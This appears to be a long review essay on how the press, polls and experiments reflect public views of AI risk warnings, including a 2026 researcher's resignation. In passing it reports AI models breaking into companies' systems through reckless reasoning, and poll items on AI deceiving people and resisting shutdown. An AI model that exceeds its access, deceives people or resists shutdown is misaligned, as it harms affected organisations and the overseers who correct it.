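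Some news coverage of AI is critical. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of leading newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. The researchers found more critical reporting than people had assumed. The tone of coverage depends heavily on the subject. The Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) reports that researchers read 498 articles about AI in Danish companies and rated 47% positive and 32% neutral. Firms that have adopted AI are easier to write about than firms that tried it and gave up, and the researchers urged journalists to write more about the firms that gave up.

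### Present harms get more coverage than extinction

The largest study comes from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They collected English-language articles from 27 countries, published from January 2022 to October 2024, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o pick out and classify any harms. This left 16,312 articles that described at least one. An article could fall into several categories:

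| Subject | Share of articles describing a harm |
|---|---|
| Economic risks | 25.3% |
| Deception and manipulation | 18.5% |
| Privacy | 13.6% |
| Discrimination and bias | 13.0% |
| Existential risk | 7.2% |
| Environmental damage | 1.9% |

Discrimination appeared almost twice as often as existential risk, which made up less than 3% of the 42,853 AI articles collected. These figures do not fit the complaint that the press was obsessed with an imaginary apocalypse, at least until late 2024.

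The classification was rough: when Allaham and colleagues compared the model's labels with 1,060 labels assigned by people, they found that the model had put 14.6% of the harms in a plainly wrong category. They kept only the broad categories in which the model found at least 70% of the cases, and for some of those only 60% to 65% of its labels were right. Even if the true share of existential risk were 1.5 times the reported share, it would still be below the figure for discrimination.

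A companion study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), used a better-tested classification on 12,385 articles from six countries over the same period. It found that 20.2% of the American articles covered discrimination or toxic content and 20.0% covered failures or limits of AI systems. The second category includes both chatbots with weak safeguards and human extinction, so it cannot be used to measure coverage of existential risk.

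Outlets with different politics also covered different kinds of stories within the same category. Right-wing American outlets covered discrimination and toxicity in 36.1% of their articles, compared with 24.9% for left-wing ones. Many of the right-wing reports were about bias against conservatives, or an image generator that portrayed America's founders as people of colour. Left-wing outlets were more likely to report on a mortgage program that rejected Black applicants or a wrongful arrest after a faulty face match. An outlet can therefore cover biased AI extensively without adding to the credibility of the people who study it.

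The researchers in both studies could not download most of the articles they had identified, often because of paywalls, so their results reflect free news sites more than newspapers such as the *New York Times*. *Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) partly fills this gap by examining the *New York Times* and *Wall Street Journal*, where societal and economic effects were also the most common subjects.

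### Did existential risk crowd out present harms?

Low coverage of extinction does not disprove the distraction claim, since even a little coverage might displace something else. Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance and leans towards the safety side, looked for signs of such displacement in 2023, after the two letters and Hinton's departure brought existential risk into the news. Grunewald used five indicators and considered none conclusive.

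| Indicator | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Government policy | Biden's October 2023 order covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, though three of four risk discussions at Bletchley concerned existential risk | Officials might have done even more about present harms otherwise |
| Google searches | Interest in most ethics advocates and organisations held steady or rose | The estimates need a doubtful causal model |
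| Twitter followers | Ethics advocates gained followers at least as fast as before | People may follow someone to watch a quarrel |
| Grants | Gebru's institute and the Algorithmic Justice League received large grants in August 2023 | Foundations plan grants many months ahead |
| Environmentalism | Concern about climate change did not clearly reduce concern about air pollution | AI researchers disagree more about which dangers are real |

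Grunewald estimated how search interest in other topics changed when searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, after allowing for general interest in AI. Searches for Emily Bender rose by 0.4 standard deviations and those for the Algorithmic Justice League by 0.3, while searches for copyright fell by 0.3. Grunewald named copyright as the only present harm that may have lost attention. But searches for "AI ethics" also fell by 0.1, and the margin of error (0.02 to 0.24) excludes zero.

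That small fall is the analysis's best evidence for the distraction claim, but it is weak. The model depends on the assumption that nothing else affects both kinds of search. A television debate between Hinton and Bender would break that assumption, since viewers might look up both. Actual searches for "AI ethics" were also a standard deviation higher after the wave of coverage than before it, probably because interest in AI was growing fast.

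People who argue about distraction may also be measuring different things. If newspapers publish 100 articles about AI one month, 40 of them on present harms, and 200 the next month, 60 of them on present harms, the share on present harms falls from 40% to 30% but the number rises by 50%. An ethics researcher competing for a slot at an AI conference might care about the share, while a campaigner trying to reach voters would care about the number.

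Later evidence does not settle whether coverage of one subject displaced coverage of another, because Allaham and colleagues pooled almost three years of news into totals. A better test would count articles on each subject week by week, before and after a sudden burst of coverage. It would also count news unrelated to AI, such as football and the weather, because stories about extinction may mostly have displaced that.

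### The coverage of September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation drew a burst of public attention. His post had 115 million views by the next day, Axios reported, and more than 150 million a day later, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026). *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, described a surge in public attention and said chief executives' calls for a slowdown had increased it further. Forlini, an AI reporter, noticed that friends who covered other subjects were asking her about the apocalypse for the first time. The singer Sheryl Crow told her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously.

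The first reports emphasised that the warning came from insiders. In *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) mentioned critics who saw hype, but thought it "reckless" to ignore people who had seen unreleased models. Axios also called Coxon a "whistleblower" and stressed the shares he had given up. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News objected that Coxon was not blowing the whistle on anyone, since he had revealed no private information. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting". Readers expect a whistleblower to have evidence of wrongdoing, and may feel cheated when there is none.

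The OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) covers a resignation that an automated system classified as a "hazard", meaning a plausible future harm, rather than an "incident", in which harm has already happened.

Within days, news outlets were covering the public's alarm itself, as in Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun* (2026). On 15 September, Brumfiel (2026) asked whether and how AI could wipe out humanity in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*. By October, Serazio was writing about the warnings as a sales pitch. These examples are not a representative sample, and a systematic count might show that the coverage developed in a different order.

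Some journalists looked for experts outside the AI companies. Hall interviewed computer security specialists for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, published in *Scientific American*. Artem Dinaburg of Trail of Bits said the recent break-ins by AI models were generally security incidents, and that better security might be a more achievable first step than alignment. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne was less reassuring. She said existing defences assume human attackers, and that thousands of cooperating AI agents may eventually find a way in. Both work for companies that sell security, so they too had an interest in how readers understood the problem.

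UW News' *Q&A* (2026), from the University of Washington's press office, gives the views of five of the university's researchers. Franziska Roesner, a security researcher, blamed missing safeguards and thought others were sensationalising the results. Ryan Calo, a law professor, wondered whether OpenAI wanted to seem as frightening as Anthropic, but still found the models' behaviour concerning. Aylin Caliskan, known for her research on bias in language models, said that people should expect unforeseen problems when complex systems interact. Chirag Shah partly agreed with Gebru that the companies were distracting people from real harms, and saw no contradiction in also agreeing with Hinton about the security threat.

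The experts disagreed partly about which cause to emphasise. Anthropic first described its models' break-ins as operational failures. In September, after finding another break-in, it also blamed the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. Hall reported that change, which supports people who worry about alignment. Noah Smith, a computer scientist on the Washington panel, used the same analysis to argue that the behaviour depended heavily on the models' tools and access. A reader could accept both points, but people who read only one article would probably trust different experts depending on which one they read.

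### Why attention is not belief

View counts are a poor measure of how many people Coxon persuaded. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, and one person can add several. Lichtenberg treated more than 100 million views as that many accounts, all in effect declaring that the subject was now respectable. News totals can also mislead, because an article that calls the danger a hoax counts as much as one that takes it seriously. Heavy coverage can draw attention to a subject without changing people's opinions of it.

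Besides the availability cascade, Lichtenberg mentions the "information cascade", in which people sensibly copy others instead of relying on their own judgement. Suppose each person has a private hint about whether a claim is true, and each hint is right two times in three. People then publicly endorse or reject the claim, one after another. If the first two endorse it, a third person whose own hint points the other way should still endorse it, because two hints outweigh one. Everyone afterwards is in the same position, so later endorsements add no information to the first two.

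If the first two people disagree, their hints cancel out and the process starts again. For a false claim, the chance that two people in a row are misled is 1/9, and the chance that both are right is 4/9. One in five false claims would therefore end up with almost everyone's endorsement. Real people behave less predictably, and Coxon's colleagues had evidence of their own, but a reader who saw the hundredth post agreeing with him had learned little more than a reader who saw the first few.

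To find out what people believe, researchers have to ask them. Politico did this in a poll that Landymore (2026) reported in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*.

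## What opinion surveys say about whom the public trusts

In September 2026 most Americans told pollsters that AI might threaten human survival. Most also said they distrusted the people who run AI companies, even though some of them were giving the same warning. Fear of AI is therefore a poor guide to whom the public believes, so it makes sense to look first at what people think of the speakers.

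### How Americans see AI scientists

The most detailed evidence comes from Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*. They used a national panel of American adults, run for the University of Pennsylvania, to measure opinion of climate scientists in November 2023, and of AI scientists and scientists in general in February 2024 and February 2025. Each of these rounds had between 1,538 and 1,716 respondents, who rated 13 statements from 1 to 5. The researchers grouped the statements into five factors:

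- Credibility means that the scientists are competent, are trustworthy and share the respondent's values.
- Prudence means that they don't cause unintended consequences, cut corners or feel superior to other people.
- Unbiasedness means that they keep their own biases out of their conclusions.
- Self-correction means that they catch mistakes, take responsibility for them and prevent fraud.
- Benefit means that their work helps the country and the respondent.

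AI scientists had the worst overall ratings of the three groups, and their ratings did not change significantly between 2024 and 2025. The table gives average scores for five of the statements. Higher scores are always more favourable.

| Statement | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
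| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Benefit me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |

Americans seem to doubt the motives of AI scientists more than their ability, as one would expect when experts work for the companies selling the product. In 2025, AI scientists scored lower than scientists in general by 0.59 points for trustworthiness, 0.52 for unintended consequences and only 0.26 for competence. Walter and colleagues attribute the poor ratings mainly to unintended consequences, the statement on which AI scientists scored lowest. The problem seems broader, because scientists in general also did fairly badly on that statement and the gap for trustworthiness was slightly wider.

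Politics had little to do with how people rated AI scientists. Liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did, and scientists in general 0.85 points higher. The difference for AI scientists was 0.48 points in 2024 and 0.28 in 2025. Ideology explained 31% of the variation in ratings of climate scientists but only 2% of the variation for AI scientists in 2025. Adding the news outlets people followed raised these figures to 49% and 7%.

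Respondents may have had different people in mind when they rated "AI scientists". One might have pictured an OpenAI engineer and another a professor who criticises OpenAI. Anyone who pictured the engineer and gave a low score for unintended consequences was agreeing with both the AI ethics and the AI safety communities, which have said for years that developers are careless. The low ratings could therefore mean that the public shares these communities' concerns, or that it distrusts them too because it doesn't distinguish them from the people building the systems.

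*U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Wisconsin survey about the technology instead of the scientists. The researchers questioned 2,519 adults online in October 2025, with funding from the university, its alumni research foundation and two private funders. Of those adults, 69.5% expected the use of AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7% expected valuable ones, so many evidently expected both. Among Democrats, 48.7% thought AI would be mostly or very risky for society, as did 47.0% of Republicans.

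The parties disagree much more about scientists. A companion report, *U.S. public attitudes on public engagement with scientists* (Mackey, Villanueva and colleagues, 2026), combined that survey with two others from the same autumn, on gene editing and on human brain tissue grown in laboratories. Of the 7,066 respondents, 51.1% agreed that scientists generally act in the public's best interests, including 68.3% of Democrats and 35.4% of Republicans. *Continuity and Change in Trust in Scientists in the United States* (Schulman, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) reports that overall trust has been high and stable for half a century but has become increasingly divided by party.

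A Republican and a Democrat may therefore be equally worried about AI and still react differently on hearing that "scientists" are worried about it. This would be a particular problem for academics, who have fewer ways than a general or a banker to present themselves as something other than scientists. But in Mackey and colleagues' surveys, 57.2% of respondents thought scientists should take an active role in policy debates about scientific issues, while the rest thought they should establish the facts and stay out. Only 20.2% thought scientists had too much influence on such debates.

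### Government, companies and independent researchers

Most Americans doubt that either the government or the industry will handle AI well. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults from Pew's panel in February 2026 and found that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly.

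| Little or no confidence in | All, 2024 | All, 2026 | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 62% | 67% | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| Companies | 59% | 59% | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

Democrats and Republicans here include people who lean towards each party. Democrats became 20 points more sceptical of the government between the two surveys, while Republicans became less sceptical. The obvious explanation is that Trump had replaced Biden, so many respondents were probably judging the president as much as any agency's knowledge of AI. The overall figure for companies did not change, but Democrats lost confidence in them while Republicans gained it.

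CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* also reports widespread scepticism, though Republicans were about evenly divided. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI*, a survey with Bentley University, reports that Americans had also become less likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly.

*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) is one of the few polls that compare independent researchers with company executives. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the pause letter. University AI researchers and international bodies were the most trusted for guidance on AI safety, followed by AI researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists, while one in five respondents trusted nobody.

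The respondents also said who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. Their top three choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, followed by the technology companies. This is compatible with the low confidence in government that Pew found, since people can want a regulator to be in charge and still expect it to do the job badly.

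The sponsor's interests are a reason to treat the results with some caution. Before answering questions about superhuman AI, respondents read a description that mentioned its enormous benefits but also said that "critics warn of extreme risks" from it. If the question about trust came after this description, the warning could have made companies look worse.

Bryson Gillette also concluded that people who knew more about AI were more worried. The pollsters measured knowledge with 16 questions about what AI could already do, including whether it could deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. Safety researchers have worked hard to publicise these abilities, so people who follow their work would score well and tend to be worried. Among high scorers, 79% considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. The pattern was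 different when people rated their own knowledge. Those who called it advanced or expert were unusually friendly to the industry, and 46% of them supported unrestricted development.

The low scorers also trusted company executives and engineers about as much as they trusted researchers at universities and non-profits. An academic's independence may matter little to people who don't follow the subject closely enough to know why it is important.

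### Believing a warning without trusting the speaker

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the clearest sign that concern and trust are separate. Quinnipiac ran the national poll of adults with its own schools of business and computing and published it on 30 September. It found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". It also found that 74% had not much trust or none at all in the leaders of AI companies, while only 3% trusted them a lot.

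These two groups must overlap considerably. Even if the 27% who did not express concern about survival all distrusted the leaders, another 47% of the sample must have been both concerned and distrustful to reach 74%. So at least 47 of every 73 concerned people, or nearly two-thirds, had little or no trust in the leaders.

The poll can't show which of several explanations accounts for this combination. People may have accepted the warnings because the executives, though distrusted, seemed to be admitting something against their own interests. They may have believed someone else, such as Hinton, or been alarmed by news of AI models breaking into companies' systems. Or they may distrust the executives because they think the technology is dangerous and the executives are building it anyway. "Trust" is also a broad word, since a respondent might expect executives to lie about their products' safety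 but still believe them when they say the products are unsafe.

The question about survival sets a low bar for concern. Someone who thinks AI has a 1% chance of causing human extinction could reasonably be "somewhat concerned" that it "could potentially" do so. The share who were very concerned, 38%, is a better measure of serious worry, but those respondents did not estimate how likely the danger was.

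Quinnipiac University Poll also asked respondents which of two dangers worried them more. People using AI to harm humanity worried 52% of them more, and autonomous AI agents doing so worried 33% more. Both communities work on misuse, though an ethics researcher might think of a government tracking protesters and a safety researcher of a terrorist designing a virus. The result therefore doesn't show that the public favors the ethics community. The question also measured only which danger worried people more, so many of the 52% may be very worried about autonomous agents too.

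Survey results depend partly on which alternatives are offered. In polling described in *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, asked voters whether they worried more about economic disruption or about AI falling out of human control. They leaned towards economic disruption. If the choice had been between loss of control and biased lending decisions, they might well have chosen loss of control.

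Other September polls had broadly similar results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September 2026, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. Two days earlier, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

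Landymore described the Politico poll as evidence that most Americans were accepting AI leaders' claims about the danger, under a headline that called these Americans "terrified". But people who see a moderate risk may not be terrified. It is also doubtful that they got their opinion from AI leaders, because few Americans in the Quinnipiac poll trusted those leaders.

People who distrust the companies also want someone else to check their work. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down. When asked about the pace of development, 47% said the companies should slow down and 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Coxon had said that a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary, and this 30% was open to something similar.

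### Did opinion change in September 2026?

No single September poll can show that opinion changed suddenly during the burst of news after Coxon's resignation, and polls with different wording may differ even when nobody has changed their mind. The best check is a question that Quinnipiac asked three times, on whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. The first two sets of figures come from Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) and from an earlier release with almost the same name as September's, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

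| Poll published | More harm than good | More good than harm | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% | 38% | 18% |
| March 2026 | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| September 2026 | 53% | 34% | 13% |

The large change came before March 2026, six months before Coxon resigned. The share expecting more harm rose by 11 points, while the share with no opinion fell by 7 and the share expecting more good fell by 4. Much of the increase in expected harm may therefore have come from people who previously had no opinion.

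Interviewers telephoned 1,397 randomly selected adults for the March poll, which had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September poll had a similar margin, the margin for the change between them is

$$\sqrt{3.3^2+3.3^2}\approx 4.7$$

points. The observed fall of 2 points could easily be chance. The true change could plausibly lie anywhere from a fall of 6.7 points to a rise of 2.7, so a large rise in general pessimism is unlikely.

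However, someone could become much more afraid of a future catastrophe and still find AI helpful in daily life, such as with homework or a tax return. Quinnipiac's March release gave no figure for concern about human survival, so this series can't rule out a sharp rise in that fear. The series is mainly evidence against the claim that the events of September turned the public against AI in general.

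Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides another baseline from an academic panel that included 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July, with 1,241 taking part in both rounds. The share who expected AI to affect the United States negatively over the next ten years was 41.9% in the first round and 39.5% in the second, a change well within the margin of error. Opposition to building new data centres nearby rose from 48.9% to 60.6% between the rounds. The panel was clearly able to detect a shift in opinion, and opposition to data centres grew without a rise in pessimism about AI.

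Polls on the pace of AI are harder to compare. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a September poll of US adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. In February, Pew had found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% about right and 2% too slowly.

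The totals for "too fast" are almost identical, but 16% of Pew's respondents chose "not sure", while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion. Without Pew's unsure respondents, the share saying "too quickly" rises to 75%, and concern appears to have dropped by about ten points by September. Neither comparison is reliable, because nobody knows how the unsure respondents would have answered if pushed to choose.

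The same problem appears over much shorter periods. YouGov (2026), polling for *The Economist* around the end of May, found that 71% of Democrats, 59% of independents and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. Earlier that month, YouGov had asked Americans a similar but not identical question, and 71% of all respondents said AI was moving too fast. These polls do show that a majority already wanted slower progress months before Amodei called for it.

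*Fox News Poll* (Balara, December 2025) reports that eight in ten registered voters also preferred careful AI development to manage risks, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries such as China. Respondents who wanted both had to choose one. Voters agreed much less about who should regulate AI.

AP-NORC instead asked about the importance of each goal separately. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten thought the government should prioritise protecting American workers and keeping AI under human control. Ortutay and Sanders report that slightly fewer than half considered competing with China highly important, although Trump had given this as his main reason for refusing to slow down. They also found that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI but few thought either party would handle it better, so voters who reject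 his position may not trust any other politician more.

### Evidence from outside the United States

International surveys mostly measure trust in scientists in general. One research team surveyed people in 68 countries, using 12 questions about scientists' competence, integrity, openness and benevolence. Lab Manager's *New Global Research Reveals Strong Public Trust in Science* reports that most people trusted scientists and that a majority wanted them more involved in making policy.

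These American surveys don't show how people in other countries regard those who warn about AI. In the American data, trust in scientists in general was a poor guide to trust in AI scientists, and it might be just as poor a guide in Britain or India. The American debate is also unusual because Trump has attacked the warnings and the leading companies are based in the United States. A German might distrust an OpenAI executive partly for being American, and a poll of Americans would not reveal that.

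### What the public thinks of the two communities

None of these polls had a question about the AI ethics or AI safety community by name, so we can only infer how the public sees them. Bryson Gillette found trust in university and non-profit researchers, which is encouraging for both communities but doesn't favour either, since both have non-profits and members at universities, such as Bengio in safety and Bender in ethics. The distrust of company leaders looks worse for the safety community, since more of its best-known members work for AI companies. But an employee who resigns or criticises the company from inside might escape some of that distrust.

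The public shares many of both communities' concerns. In Bryson Gillette's poll, 66% thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 65% said the same of concentrating power in whoever creates it. For AI that matched human experts, 64% objected to systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways, 61% to mass unemployment and 61% to military surveillance and automated weapons. These differences are too small to show that the public takes one community's subject much more seriously than the other's. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 69% expected AI to have a negative effect on personal privacy and data security, and 58% on jobs.

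People can share researchers' concerns without having learned them from researchers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his greatest concern was losing his job, and that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. He could have imagined that without reading a paper on the exploitation of labour. Similarly, someone who fears a machine takeover may have got the idea from a film.

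Surveys that ask about the communities by name might not help much. Even Aaronson once confused the two names, and most people have had less reason to learn the difference. Respondents might just say they approve of ethics and safety. A more useful survey would describe what each group studies, or name individuals such as Gebru and Hinton, and let respondents say they had never heard of them.

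## Experiments on how warnings change opinion

Surveys can show that people are worried about AI but not what made them worried. In an experiment, researchers choose at random who reads a warning, so if the readers' opinions then differ from those of the other participants, the warning is probably the reason. The largest experiments on AI warnings concern the distraction claim. Very few experiments on AI warnings test whether it matters who gives the warning.

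### Extinction headlines and present harms

If the distraction claim holds for individual opinion, people who read about extinction should worry less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* on 10,800 people recruited online. They questioned 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

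Participants in three randomly chosen groups read five headlines with short opening passages. One group read about AI as a catastrophic threat, another about its present harms and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not tone.

Participants then rated statements about each kind of outcome. In February they rated how capable AI was of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up an outcome's likelihood with its seriousness, so in May they asked separately about its likelihood within ten years and its impact if it happened. In June they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

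The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines on average ratings. The p-value, adjusted for the number of hypotheses, is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
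| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
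| Likelihood of immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, though only by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms are also positive, the opposite of what the distraction claim predicts, but most are too small to distinguish from zero.

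The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in May, when people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less. This result narrowly missed statistical significance, and it is the best evidence for the distraction claim in the three studies. But the larger June study did not reproduce it. Based on the June p-values, the headlines are unlikely to have lowered ratings of either the likelihood or the impact of immediate harms by more than about 0.2 points out of ten. The May result may be due to chance or to differences between the studies. Half the May participants were British, and everyone in the May study rated one statement of each kind, while the June participants rated all of them.

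In June, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. Someone picturing the end of humanity would presumably have rated its impact higher than that of job losses, so some participants may not have taken the existential statements literally.

### Why opinions do not settle the question of money

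The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* took this research to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". It also objected to Hoes calling existential risk "sci-fi doom" when announcing the paper. The phrase arguably makes the finding more credible to the safety community, since it suggests that Hoes did not want to help them. Hoes concluded more cautiously in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

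The cautious version is better, because people can rate themselves more worried about extinction without rating themselves less worried about bias. But a foundation can't spend the same million dollars on both, and a doctoral student usually has to choose one subject. Suppose a legislator's concern is 7 out of 10 for bias and 4 for extinction, and a committee divides 12 hearings in proportion to those ratings. Bias gets about 7.6 hearings. If alarming headlines then raise the legislator's concern about extinction to 5, bias gets only 7, though the legislator cares about it as much as before. Alarm could also persuade the committee to hold more hearings on AI, in which case both subjects might gain.

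The effects in the table also depend on the control group, since they compare people who read about extinction with people who read nothing. In practice, an editor who runs a story about extinction may drop one about present harms, such as a biased hiring program. To measure the effect of that substitution, researchers would compare people who read about extinction with people who read about present harms. The first two studies also had participants rank outcomes, which forces a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi based their test of the distraction claim on the ratings.

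These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make individuals stop caring about present harms. They don't cover years of exposure, and they provide little evidence about grants, careers or legislation. Grunewald's figures on grants and searches help with some of those questions, but they are less conclusive because nobody assigned the warnings at random.

### Can an essay change a specialist's mind?

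Specialists might react differently from the public, because they can check an argument and have usually heard it before. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in AI. Most were academics, and about 9% were safety researchers. Each read one of four passages, chosen at random:

- Stuart Russell's "Myths and Moonshine", a summary of the alignment problem by the co-author of a leading AI textbook
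- Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an older warning that deals mainly with other technologies
- an extract from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of the near future
- a *WIRED* article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which did not mention extinction and served as the baseline

Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. The statements included claims that catastrophic risks are generally overstated and that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Opinion moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to show that the reading had any effect. Participants found Russell's passage the most convincing. Some who disliked their reading complained that it simply extended a line on a graph into the future.

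Field suggests that experts hold robust worldviews and may be defensive about them. This is possible, but the experiment was too small to show it. Only 87 people continued after the reading, or about 22 for each passage. Even if experts' answers before and after the reading were strongly correlated (at 0.8, say), a comparison of two passages would miss a real difference of a quarter of a point about four times in five. That is about how much the extinction headlines moved Hoes and Gilardi's participants, so Field could have gotten the same result even if experts were just as persuadable as the public.

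Some answers also had limited room to change. Before reading anything, 77% of participants agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought the risks were overstated. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed took part, and those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

Field also found that 63% of the experts had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Those who knew less about such ideas tended to be less worried. Field thinks unfamiliarity may explain much of the scepticism, but the cause could run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

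### A book talk at Harvard

An event at Harvard on 11 March 2026 seems to show that newcomers are much easier to persuade than experts. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares (2026) report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

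About 180 people attended, and 89 answered surveys before and after the event. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down |
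|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The remaining attendee had heard nothing about the subject before. The fall among the experts came from two people out of ten. None of the ten moved up, but that is weak evidence that they differed from the people who had heard a great deal. If each expert had the same 22% chance of moving up as that group, there would still be about an 8% chance that none of them did.

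A more serious weakness of the design is that it had no control group. Some people may have given higher numbers because they had just listened for an hour to a speaker who wanted them to, even though the survey was anonymous. Forty people answered only the first survey, and they may have been less impressed than those who answered both. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and their starting median was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023.

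The survey also asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone who heard many new and persuasive arguments might have decided that they had known only "a little" beforehand, while someone who heard nothing new might have chosen "a great deal". The event itself could therefore have helped create the link between unfamiliarity and persuasion.

If the pattern is real, supporters of Soares could say that the arguments are good and experts had already taken them into account, while critics could say that newcomers don't know the objections. A better study would admit a random half of the people who applied for tickets and survey all the applicants a month later, because in Hovland and Weiss's experiment the advantage of a trusted source had disappeared after four weeks.

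### What makes a warning stronger

A longer warning than a few headlines can change some opinions a lot without clearly changing others. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of three articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms. Afterwards the readers thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that testing could make it safe. They did not clearly become more worried about losing control of AI, although the packet was about catastrophe. The study had no control group for this packet, and most of the questions differed before and after the reading. The result about society is the most reliable because that question was the same both times.

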